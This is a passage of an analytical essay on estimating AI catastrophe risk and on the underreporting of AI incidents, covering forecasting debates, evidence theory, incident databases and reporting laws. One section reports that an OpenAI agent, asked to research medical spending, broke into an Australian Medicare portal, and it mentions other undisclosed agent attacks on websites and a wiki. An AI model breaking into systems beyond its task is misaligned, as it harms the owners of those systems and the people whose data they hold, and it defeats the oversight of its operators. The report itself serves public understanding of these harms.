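An explicit number proved more useful in the dispute that prompted Kent's paper. In 1999 some people feared that a new particle collider at Brookhaven in New York could create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Similar collisions occur in nature, and the Moon and stars have survived them. Two groups of physicists used that survival to calculate upper limits on the risk. One group's main limit was 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life, which it called "safe and stringent".

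Kent multiplied this limit by the world's population of about six billion and got an expected toll of up to 120 deaths. He doubted that anyone would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. The other group had described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", and removed such reassurances after he criticised them. Kent stressed that these figures were upper limits, not estimates, and that the true risk was zero if current theory was right. He could find the mistake only because the physicists had published numbers, and defenders of estimates hope that publishing them will expose mistakes in this way.

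### Does not knowing the risk make it small?

Others take uncertainty as a reason to go ahead with AI. In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued on his blog that nobody can foresee the effects of AI, just as nobody foresaw those of the printing press or fossil fuels. He called existential risk a "distant possibility", like every other future people might imagine, and thought society should proceed.

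Scott Alexander (2023) objected in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that Cowen had moved from having no idea what will happen to assuming that it will be fine. If an alien starship a hundred miles long were approaching Earth, Alexander argued, nobody would be reassured by not knowing what to expect. He also recalled doctors who said early in the Covid pandemic that there was "no evidence" of the virus spreading between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

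Cowen could answer that major inventions have generally turned out well. Alexander replies that the risk estimate depends on the *reference class*, the set of past cases used to calculate a frequency. If AI belongs with the hundred or so major inventions since the start of agriculture, none of which killed everyone, the risk looks close to zero. If it belongs with the dozen or so times a more intelligent human species arose and, on his account, wiped out its predecessor, the risk looks close to 100 per cent. Either choice needs an argument, and he thinks Cowen gave none.

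Alexander's objection shows that we can't infer safety from ignorance, but it doesn't establish how large the risk is. He proposes giving any statement a probability of 50 per cent under total uncertainty, but the estimate then depends on how one divides the possibilities. With two outcomes, extinction and survival, the risk of extinction is 1 in 2. If survival is split into a good future and a bad one, and all three outcomes are given equal probability, the risk falls to 1 in 3. Alexander himself raises this objection against listing a hundred possible outcomes and concluding that extinction has a 1 per cent chance.

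Alexander does not apply the 50 per cent rule to AI, because he does not consider himself totally uncertain about it. He estimated a 33 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction. That figure needs reasons as much as Cowen's "distant possibility" does, but in the essay Alexander says only that he had thought about the question a lot.

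## The view that neither counts nor probabilities should decide

Alexander's 33 per cent and Cowen's "distant possibility" are both personal judgements, and some critics think governments should act on neither. The best known are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they accept that nobody can work out the chance of human extinction from past events, but they deny that forecasters' numbers can take the place of a historical record. They want governments to choose policies that are worth having whatever the risk turns out to be.

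### Three ways to support an estimate

Anyone can state a probability, so Narayanan and Kapoor ask how a forecaster could persuade a sceptic to believe it. They know of only three ways to do this.

An *inductive* estimate uses the frequency of similar past events, known as a reference class. A car insurer looks at accidents among comparable drivers, and choosing a different group of drivers might change the result by about 20 per cent, which insurers can tolerate. Choosing a reference class is harder for political events. No country had left the euro by 2015, but the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock pointed out that a Greek exit could still count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For extinction from AI, people have suggested the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan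 and Kapoor answer that none of these bears on whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. They admit that choosing a reference class always takes some intuition, so the difference between AI and car accidents is one of degree.

A *deductive* estimate comes from a model of how the event would happen. A poker player can calculate the chance of a good hand because everyone knows what is in the deck. Researchers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact in a similar way, using physics and records of small impacts. For AI, some researchers have assumed that a machine would need about as much computation as a human brain to match its abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor find this assumption much shakier than the asteroid models, and it doesn't address loss of control.

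That leaves the *subjective* probabilities that Bostrom relied on, which forecasters may not be able to explain. In one large tournament, some participants' estimates differed by a factor of 100 or more. Narayanan and Kapoor think that skill at ordinary forecasts is little reason to trust someone's forecasts about AI and extinction. Similarly, if someone who was excellent at predicting elections announced that aliens would land within a year, few people would believe it.

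They also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They haven't measured either effect. They mention that some biases could push estimates down, but set these aside because the people who want restrictions rely on high estimates.

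### What a government owes the people it restricts

Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasts as research or to companies using them, but they treat governments differently because governments can force people to comply. They appeal to a principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On that principle, a government that forbids the release of open AI models owes an explanation to the people and companies who would have benefited from them. An official who cites a forecaster's estimate of 10 per cent has not given that explanation unless the forecaster can say how they arrived at it.

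This is a strong argument against using a number alone to justify a ban. It is weaker as an argument for leaving AI unrestricted, because that decision can also harm people who never agreed to it. The victims of an AI disaster could reasonably ask why the government judged the danger too small to act on. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit freedom. That rule is defensible, but it reflects a view about whether restricting AI needlessly is worse than failing to prevent a disaster.

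Their essay also takes a position on existential risk, concluding that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase it. A reader commented that uncertainty applies to both sides, and asked how they could be confident in that conclusion if forecasts are so unreliable.

### Two forecasters and a trillion predictions

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's track record can't show whether they exaggerate rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who predict different sets of events. In both sets, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1 per cent, and so gives a one-in-a-million event a probability ten thousand times too high.

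Researchers grade such forecasts with scoring rules. The *Brier score* is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The *logarithmic score* is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.1 per cent and, as expected, doesn't happen. F's Brier penalty is 0.000001 and G's is 0.0001. A forecast of 50 per cent gets a penalty of 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

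G's caution therefore costs very little on each rare event, and only 1 per cent of the events are rare enough for it to matter. If ε is G's minimum forecast, F's average advantage over all events is roughly ε²/4 under the logarithmic rule and ε³/3 under the Brier rule. With ε at 0.01, these come to about 0.000025 and 0.0000003. Luck has a much larger effect on the scores. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so chance typically moves an average of *N* scores by √(0.1/*N*). F's advantage becomes visible only when *N* is large enough to make that quantity about as small as the advantage:

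- logarithmic rule: *N* ≈ 1/ε⁴, or about a hundred million forecasts
- Brier rule: *N* ≈ 1/ε⁶, or about a trillion forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a habit of overestimating rare events is "simply empirically undetectable". That goes too far, because much of the difficulty comes from how they set up the example. If F and G answered the same questions, they would get identical scores on 99 per cent of them, and luck would affect both alike. About 100,000 questions would then be enough to detect the habit under either rule. If every question concerned an event with a chance below 1 per cent, about a thousand would be enough. The real obstacle is again the missing reference class, because a forecasting website could conceivably collect a thousand questions about rare events, but not a thousand that resemble human extinction from AI.

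They also point out that the logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, and they infer that unsure forecasters will choose the high end of their range. They explain in a footnote that, strictly speaking, the rule rewards reporting the average. Someone who finds 1 in 100 and 1 in a million equally believable should answer about 1 in 200. A cost-benefit calculation would need the same figure, though it may look inflated.

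### Does refusing a number remove the judgement?

Hickman (2024), a Metaculus employee writing in a personal capacity, replied to the essay in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. Hickman argued that Narayanan and Kapoor have their own model of the future but don't put numbers on it. They say that restricting AI would increase the risk, but Hickman asks by how much, and also asks which range of estimates their recommended policies are meant to suit. In Hickman's view, they still make a judgement when they leave out the numbers, but critics can't see it.

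Hickman gives an example of what numbers can add. One person puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1 in a million and another at 10 per cent. Both would worry more if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The first person gives such an attack a 1 per cent chance, and would raise their estimate of the risk of extinction to 1 in 1,000 if it happened. These figures contradict each other, because a 1 per cent chance of an attack followed by a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction already makes 1 in 100,000, ten times the person's original estimate. Hickman doesn't mention the contradiction, but it helps the case for numbers, since nobody could have found it if the person had only said "very unlikely".

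The person could remove the contradiction by changing any of the three figures, though, and consistent figures can still be wrong. People can also misunderstand each other even when they give numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, as head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15 per cent. They would call someone an optimist only if that person's estimate were about a thousandth of hers.

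The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to publish their methods and evidence, and Hickman thinks the scenarios and warning signs that forecasters identify while making estimates matter more than the details of the estimates. They still disagree about whether officials should use a number that nobody can justify. Hickman's objection shows that Narayanan and Kapoor can't avoid having a view of the odds, but it doesn't give officials a reason to trust anyone else's view.

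### Belief and plausibility

A single probability also hides how much the forecaster doesn't know. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes instead using two numbers from a branch of mathematics called evidence theory.

If you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, how likely is a star on the next roll?

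*Belief* measures the evidence for an outcome. One side out of six definitely has a star, so belief is 1/6. *Plausibility* is 1 minus the evidence against the outcome. Two sides are definitely blank, so plausibility is 4/6. The true chance of a star must lie between 1/6, if the hidden sides are all blank, and 4/6, if they all have stars.

Anyone who wants a single probability has to assume something about the hidden sides. Lohn suggests 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star. Someone who thinks each hidden side has a 50% chance of having a star would say 5/12. You can't tell from the visible sides which assumption is correct.

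Lohn records an expert's position as three numbers that add up to one: the evidence for a catastrophe, the evidence against it, and ignorance. In this notation, the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Lohn converts the numbers to a probability by leaving out ignorance and dividing the evidence for by the total evidence. A stated probability of 0.25 could then mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], from an expert who claims to know everything relevant, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], from one who knows almost nothing. A policymaker who hears only "25 per cent" can't tell these experts apart, although the first gives catastrophe a plausibility of 0.25 and the second 0.997.

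The difference matters even more when an analyst combines the judgements of several experts. Suppose two experts with independent evidence are 15 and 20 per cent certain of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85 and 80 per cent represent ignorance, neither expert has evidence against a catastrophe, and their combined belief in one is 1 − (0.85 × 0.80) = 0.32. If the remainders represent evidence against a catastrophe, the experts partly contradict each other. Multiplying their numbers then gives 0.03 for agreement that it will happen, 0.68 for agreement that it won't, and 0.29 for conflict. *Dempster's rule* removes the conflict and scales up the other two numbers until they add up to one, while *Yager's rule* treats the conflict as ignorance.

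| The rest of each expert's certainty | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Evidence against | Dempster's | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Evidence against | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 |

The same two opening statements can therefore produce a belief of 3 per cent or 32 per cent. Lohn calls this an important shortcoming and warns that when sources conflict, belief and plausibility may no longer be lower and upper bounds on a probability.

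Nobody knows how many outcomes are possible with AI, which also makes it different from the die. It is easy to say that half the information about a six-sided die is missing, but an expert on AI has to guess how much is missing. Lohn concedes that experts would still be trying to "quantify the unknowable", and that policymakers should be as sceptical of these estimates as of probabilities.

### When the bounds are wide

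Upper and lower bounds on a probability are sometimes enough to settle a decision. For the legislator considering a $1 billion safety law, the law is worth its cost if the chance of disaster is above 1 in 500, or 0.002. If the bounds are 0.01 and 0.3, the whole range is above the threshold, and the legislator can vote for the law without choosing a single probability. If the bounds are 0.001 and 0.997, the threshold falls between them, and the legislator can't decide from the bounds alone.

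The legislator then needs a rule for acting in ignorance. Voting by belief means demanding evidence of danger before restricting anyone, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor want, while voting by plausibility means restricting developers unless there is evidence of safety. Lohn doesn't choose between these rules, but expects that ignorance about AI may lead to "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and more aggressive policy. Plausibility can be close to 1 simply because nobody has looked for evidence against the danger, so officials should be careful.

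Wide bounds are more useful for deciding what to research. Lohn wants officials to ask experts separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. Two experts who give very different probabilities might agree about the evidence for a catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it, and research could then focus on that disagreement.

### Policies for every future

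Narayanan and Kapoor restated their case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They added that a cost-benefit calculation would fail even with a good estimate of the risk, because nobody can reliably say whether some policies would make a catastrophe more or less likely. They value the AI Incident Database but don't want to rely on it, since its entries depend on what journalists choose to report. Instead they recommend *robustness*, which means preferring policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the main assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong.

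In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor warned policymakers against "the false comfort of prediction" in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Most observers had not foreseen that chatbots would feed some users' delusions, and the election manipulation that many had predicted had not materialised.

Climate researchers have a more formal version of this approach called *robust decision-making*, which Lempert (2025) describes in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*. Analysts compare policies across many scenarios and try to improve the decision rather than the prediction. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* recommends the same method for AI, using software that generates thousands of scenarios.

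*AI Preparedness*, by the European think tank CFG, applies a simpler version of this approach to five futures, ranging from a plateau in AI progress to a "takeoff" in which AI systems automate their own improvement. Evaluators rated more than 40 policies on criteria including urgency, difficulty and performance in each future, and named their ten favourites. CFG kept 20, including AI-powered cyber defence and paying AI experts in government nearly what industry pays. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) of the RAND Corporation likewise ask the United States to prioritise avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes.

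### Can such policies avoid the question of likelihood?

If a policy is better than the alternative in every future under consideration, its advantage doesn't depend on how likely each future is. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor looked for such policies with the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has AI soon far surpassing humans. Although they disagree widely about the future, both groups backed mandatory disclosure of safety measures, independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They also agreed that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems.

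But someone first has to decide which futures to consider. The probability of an alien landing is as hard to calculate as that of an AI takeover, but nobody plans AI policy around an alien landing because people judge it too unlikely. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal for keeping governments' options open, begins by assuming a "real possibility" of AI as transformative as the industrial revolution within ten years. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends early, adaptable action. It also recommends thresholds for acceptable risk, which officials can't apply without some idea of how large the risk is.

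Likelihood matters most when a policy helps in one future and does harm in another. Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four groups and expect three to help regardless of how AI develops. The fourth includes promoting competition and releasing open models. They think these measures will help if AI develops like earlier technologies, but might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing them cautiously for now and being ready to change course.

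Anyone who supports open models for their average benefit is therefore assuming something about the odds, as is anyone who votes against the safety law because of its cost. If the harm in the dangerous future would be 99 times the benefit in the ordinary one, releasing the models is worthwhile on average only when the chance of the dangerous future is below 1 per cent.

Narayanan and Kapoor would probably reject any figures for the harm and the benefit too, and say that leaving people free needs less justification than restricting them. But they don't treat that as an absolute rule. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026, they call an intervention more extraordinary the more it acts on anticipated harms, restricts people who are not directly responsible or bypasses normal government procedures. They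 write that such measures need a stronger justification, but that precaution may sometimes be warranted. Whether the justification is strong enough depends partly on how likely the harm is. Their objection to limiting access to powerful models also depends on a forecast that limits would delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by only a few months.

Because they are ready to change course, being wrong would do less harm. In the joint statement they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be mistaken, and that this is more likely if AI systems come to improve themselves. Governments could support open models now and restrict later ones if that happened, but they could not recall models people had already downloaded. The plan therefore depends on warning signs appearing early enough and on officials recognising them.

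## How much past harm the records miss

Officials who plan to change course when warning signs appear may miss those signs, because many AI harms never come to their attention. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, Booth (2026) quotes Daniel Atherton of the AI Incident Database, who calls all the world's reporting "a fraction of the lived realities of everybody experiencing AI harms", but nobody knows how large that fraction is.

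### From a harm to an entry

Suppose a bank's software wrongly rejects a woman's loan application. Before the rejection can enter the AI Incident Database, she has to find out that software made the decision, which the bank may never tell her. Then she, or someone she tells, has to complain publicly, a journalist has to decide the story is worth writing, and somebody has to submit the article. If half the cases that reached each of these four steps got past it, about 6 per cent would enter the database. The editors are also less likely to find the article themselves if it is in Albanian.

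Sometimes the person harmed never used the AI system. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,331 reported incidents involving children. In one of them, students in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used an app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nudes. The girls had no account with the app. A company that learns of problems only through its customers' complaints would probably not hear about a case like this, because its customers did the harm.

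If artists gradually lose work to image generators, or students slowly stop thinking for themselves, there is no single event for a journalist to report. According to *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), incident databases therefore probably miss most such cumulative harms.

Even recorded incidents can lack important facts. Booth found that the AI developer was unknown in more than a third of the incidents since 2023. Atherton's explanation is that when a deepfake scam spreads on Facebook, reporters can name Facebook's owner, Meta, but seldom know which tool the scammers used.

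All this makes the database a better guide to what people report than to what happens, as *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns. The number of articles attached to an incident is also a poor measure of the attention it received, because a single enthusiastic volunteer has often submitted most of them.

### Old incidents in new entries

The database's editors can recover some of what they missed by searching old news. Between February and April 2026 they added 109 incidents, many from south-eastern Europe, where Atherton had been searching local news and fact-checking sites. The additions include a reportedly faked video of the Croatian footballer Luka Modrić from 2023 and Bulgarian advertisements from 2024 in which familiar local figures appeared to endorse joint-pain remedies.

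One of the entries added in the next three months concerns Google's earthquake alerts for Android phones, which reportedly underestimated the major earthquake in Turkey in February 2023 and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. The incident took more than three years to reach the database, so obscurity can't be the only reason for long delays. Atherton says the lag varies considerably between incidents.

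Counting incidents by the date they happened, not the date editors added them, keeps a productive search like the one in Kosovo from looking like a sudden rise in harm. But it undercounts recent months, because editors have not yet added all the incidents. Annual totals for past years avoid most of this undercount, but they are still affected by journalists paying more attention to AI. Atherton told Booth that this attention explains part of the increase since 2022.

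Searches like these prove that the record was incomplete, but their results can't be scaled up to a world total, because a search of the same length in another region might find far more or almost nothing.

### Why companies keep incidents private

Companies know about many failures that journalists never hear about. When Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018, he hoped that companies and governments would contribute their own records. Eight years later, most have not. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) mainly blames companies' fear of being sued.

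Someone who sues a company for damages must show that the company caused harm, which is what a good incident file describes. In an American lawsuit, the person suing can demand such files during *discovery*, when each side must hand over relevant documents. A company that investigates its own failures thoroughly may be gathering evidence for its opponents. McGregor thinks this deterrent to investigating could grow stronger. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and roughly 2,000 other lawsuits were waiting for the outcome.

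Many companies keep user complaints, bug reports and lists of flaws in their models. These contain some of the same information as incident reports but don't describe it as harm. McGregor advises companies to also collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn each one into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This might well make products safer, but it wouldn't add the incidents to the public record.

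Governments could collect incident reports themselves, as American agencies do for air accidents and bad reactions to medicines. McGregor thinks politics is the main obstacle. Most people agree that a government should gather reports of security weaknesses in software, since fixing them benefits both companies and their customers. A government register of harms would be much more controversial because it could help people sue powerful companies. He suggests that governments start with security incidents and broaden the collection later. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define the main terms and open a path to federal reporting, starting with voluntary measures.

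A voluntary scheme can fail because people won't report their mistakes to an agency that may fine them, which is also why companies keep quiet now. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, examined nine industries, including aviation and nuclear power, and found that few reporting systems both help an industry learn and hold companies responsible. They suggest that AI may need separate systems for learning and for punishment. The US aviation regulator already runs at least eight separate voluntary programmes for pilots, technicians and other staff.

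Fear of lawsuits is probably not the only reason companies keep quiet about incidents. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had confirmed an attack by its agents on a wiki only after Reuters wrote about it. Unnamed employees said that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, while the company denied that its lawyers had done so. OpenAI also argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents. That is true in most of the world, so each company decides for itself.

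### The break-in at Medicare

The Australian government took twelve weeks to notice that an AI agent had broken into one of its websites. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An internal OpenAI agent, which someone had asked to research medical spending, hacks into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme |
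| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach after reviewing old runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that the agency responsible for Medicare keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a security weakness |

The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email. By 24 September, the government had told the public that the agent had accessed public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company had taken "way too long" to come forward (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

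OpenAI accounts for nearly all of the delay. It seems to have been unaware of what its agent had done for up to eight weeks, and then took another four to write to the Australians. The victim didn't know about the breach either. If OpenAI had not gone back through what it described as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", the break-in might never have been discovered.

One case can't show how common such delays are, but it does suggest that some missing incidents are in company logs that nobody has searched, so even an honest company would fail to report them. Outside researchers soon found further attacks that OpenAI had not disclosed, including some on Australian government sites, according to *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026).

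### What companies tell their investors

American securities law gives companies a strong reason to be open about AI. A company registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission must tell investors about its *material* risks, those a reasonable investor would think important, and may be liable if it misleads them. If companies described incidents well in their filings, the filings could fill some of the gaps in news coverage.

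*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 9,001 incidents from three public databases (the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and AIAAIC) with 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or used the AI systems involved. Language models sorted the incidents and the warnings in the filings into 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed risk warnings both before and after the incident, so the researchers could check whether it had ever mentioned that type of risk.

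| Had the company disclosed the type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |
| Both before and after | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 per cent. The researchers found that filings by Google's parent company, Alphabet, already covered the first type of risk, but no filing before or after mentioned the second. Across all companies, filings covered 67 per cent of incidents in which a system failed or came under attack, but only 2 per cent of those that damaged public information, democracy or the distribution of power, perhaps because such incidents rarely hurt the company.

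The companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7 per cent. Their coverage of risk types has improved a great deal, with the share of incidents whose type the company never mentioned falling from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026. But a general sentence about what AI might do wrong counts as coverage, and such a warning doesn't help anyone find out about actual incidents.

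Every incident in the comparison was already in a public database, so these figures don't measure underreporting. Filings also aren't meant to be lists of accidents, and Alphabet could reasonably decide that one bad chatbot answer makes no difference to its investors. The comparison also leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. It is still good evidence that the public can't rely on securities filings to learn about incidents that journalists miss, because companies that seldom acknowledge public incidents in their filings are unlikely to reveal others there.

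### Can drug safety supply a figure?

Drug-safety researchers have measured underreporting directly. Doctors can report suspected side effects to a national scheme, but many don't. Researchers estimate how many side effects go unreported by monitoring a group of patients closely, counting the reactions and checking how many reached the scheme. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed studies that did this. *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms* reports that their review covered 37 studies from 12 countries and found a median of 94 per cent unreported, with the middle half of the estimates between 82 and 98 per cent. For specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was still 85 per cent.

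The same percentage may not hold for AI. If the 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025 were 6 per cent of the total, the true number would be about 6,000, but reporting rates vary enormously even within medicine. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which only 4 per cent of 674 episodes of a life-threatening skin reaction reached the national scheme. At one Australian centre, doctors had reported 71.6 per cent of severe skin reactions. Outside medicine, Wei and Heim cite an estimate that US aviation's reporting systems capture 91 per cent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife.

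| Where the reporting rate comes from | Share reported | True AI total for 2025 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Severe skin reaction, Canada | 4% | 9,050 |
| Drug reactions, Hazell and Shakir's median | 6% | 6,030 |
| Severe skin reactions, one Australian centre | 71.6% | 510 |
| Aircraft striking wildlife, United States | 91% | 400 |

These totals differ by a factor of more than 20 because reporting rates depend on who reports and how, and none of them is an estimate of AI incidents. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, cite an earlier review that found a strong link between underreporting and what health professionals know and believe about it. A doctor usually knows which drugs a patient has taken and has an official form for reporting adverse reactions. The AI Incident Database mostly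 depends on journalists, who choose stories for other reasons, and on victims, who may not know that AI was involved.

Drug researchers can also compare voluntary reports with studies that actively look for reactions. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán et al., 2022) did this for two eye medicines, comparing the number of voluntary reports per daily dose sold with the number of reactions per dose in such a study. An equivalent study of AI would take a random sample of a company's logs, have people look for harm in each conversation or task, and check how many of the harms had reached a public record. OpenAI's search of old runs was a step in this direction, though it covered agents in training and testing rather than the public's use of its products. The logs would still miss harms that happen later, such as when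 someone follows bad medical advice after closing the chat.

### Estimating the total from two lists

Biologists can estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and later catching a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch have marks, the biologists probably marked about a fifth of all the fish. This method is called *capture-recapture*, and two lists of incidents can take the place of the two catches.

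Suppose one list has 300 incidents and another has 200, with 40 on both. The first list then contains 40 of the 200 incidents on the second, or 20 per cent. If it also contains 20 per cent of all incidents, the total must be five times its length:

estimated total = 300 × 200 / 40 = 1,500

Together the lists have 300 + 200 − 40 = 460 different incidents, which leaves an estimated 1,040 on neither. Because the overlap is small, chance alone makes this estimate imprecise, and the true total, listed and unlisted, could easily be anywhere from 1,100 to 1,900.

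The larger problem is that the method assumes an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. AI incident lists don't meet this condition, because they draw on the same news. If 5,000 incidents happened but only 1,500 made the news, and each list is a random selection from those 1,500, the two lists will still share about 40 incidents and the formula will still give 1,500. The estimate leaves out the other 3,500, which had no chance of appearing on either list.

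The estimate becomes even lower if the editors of both lists prefer the same sensational stories. If this raised the overlap from 40 to 100, the estimated total would fall to 600. Missed matches raise the estimate. Two articles about the same event may give different dates or leave out the victim's name, and if the researchers recognised only 20 of the 40 shared incidents, they would estimate a total of 3,000.

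For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press, for cases involving AI agents. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487 records. They warn that the duplicates can't be used to estimate how many events nobody disclosed, because the sources overlap and are not random samples.

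A list of incidents that doesn't depend on publicity would help much more than another collection of news. It could draw on insurance claims or confidential reports from employees. Aviation already has several such channels. Wei and Heim report that air traffic staff supply 7 per cent of the reports in the US wildlife-strike database and add information to another 7 per cent that someone else also filed.

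### When the missing share is unknown

Researchers can sometimes draw a conclusion without estimating how many incidents are missing, by working out how much those incidents could change the answer. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach for incomplete data, and *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) recommends it for comparing AI systems with different levels of automation. It gives a range instead of a single number, and the range widens as the share of unreported incidents grows.

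The fleet of driverless taxis described earlier had 10 recorded incidents per 100,000 trips in its first year and 5 in its second. If *u* is the share of incidents that went unreported, then:

true rate = recorded rate / (1 − *u*)

Suppose *u* could be anything from zero to one half, and could differ between the years. The true rate was then between 10 and 20 in the first year and between 5 and 10 in the second. Even in the worst case, the rate did not rise, so the operator can truthfully say that the taxis became no more dangerous. If as many as 60 per cent of incidents could be missing, the ranges become 10 to 25 and 5 to 12.5. These ranges overlap, so the rate may have risen.

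Showing that at least half of the incidents were recorded in each year would be enough to settle that dispute. For most kinds of AI harm, nobody has shown even this, and the number of trips or their equivalent is also unknown. Without a limit on *u*, the true rate has no useful upper limit.

The records are more useful as a minimum count. Mengesha and colleagues think underreporting is so widespread that even a database that counts some incidents twice probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm. This seems right for wrongful arrests, where court papers usually support the claims. It is less certain for harms such as chatbots encouraging violence, because the databases record allegations, some of which may be false.

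### What the law requires companies to report

The European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office since August 2025. The Act also requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, to report serious incidents to national authorities. But an amendment has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). If the reporting duty is postponed with the rest, few reports about high-risk systems will arrive before those dates.

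California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, gives AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that only the largest models reach. China has had a narrower rule since August 2023. According to Wei and Heim, it requires AI companies to give users a way to report problems and to tell the government about illegal content.

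Booth and McGregor point out that the European and Californian laws cover only the most serious cases. Under SB 53, for example, losing control of a model counts only if someone is killed or injured. The Medicare break-in caused no deaths or injuries, so OpenAI probably did not have to report it under that part of the law. A wrongly refused loan would not qualify in California either. Neither law requires companies to publish these reports, so the AI Incident Database may gain little from them unless officials share what they learn.

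Stricter laws could lower reporting thresholds, require companies to search their logs and protect employees who speak up. The number of known incidents might then rise many times over, even if harm did not increase. The laws would have less effect on the count of the worst cases, because nobody could overlook an event that killed thousands of people, though investigators might not discover AI's part in it. Even if every incident were reported and its cause correctly identified, the count would still be zero for a catastrophe that has not happened.

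## What a record without a catastrophe shows

A count of zero can still be used to estimate an upper limit on a risk. Doctors often need to know this limit, because a surgeon who has performed an operation 50 times without a death can't promise that nobody will ever die of it. Statisticians have a simple rule for calculating it. The driverless taxis made four million trips without a software fault sending every car through a red light at once, and the rule also shows how little that record establishes about the risk of such a fault.

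### The rule of three

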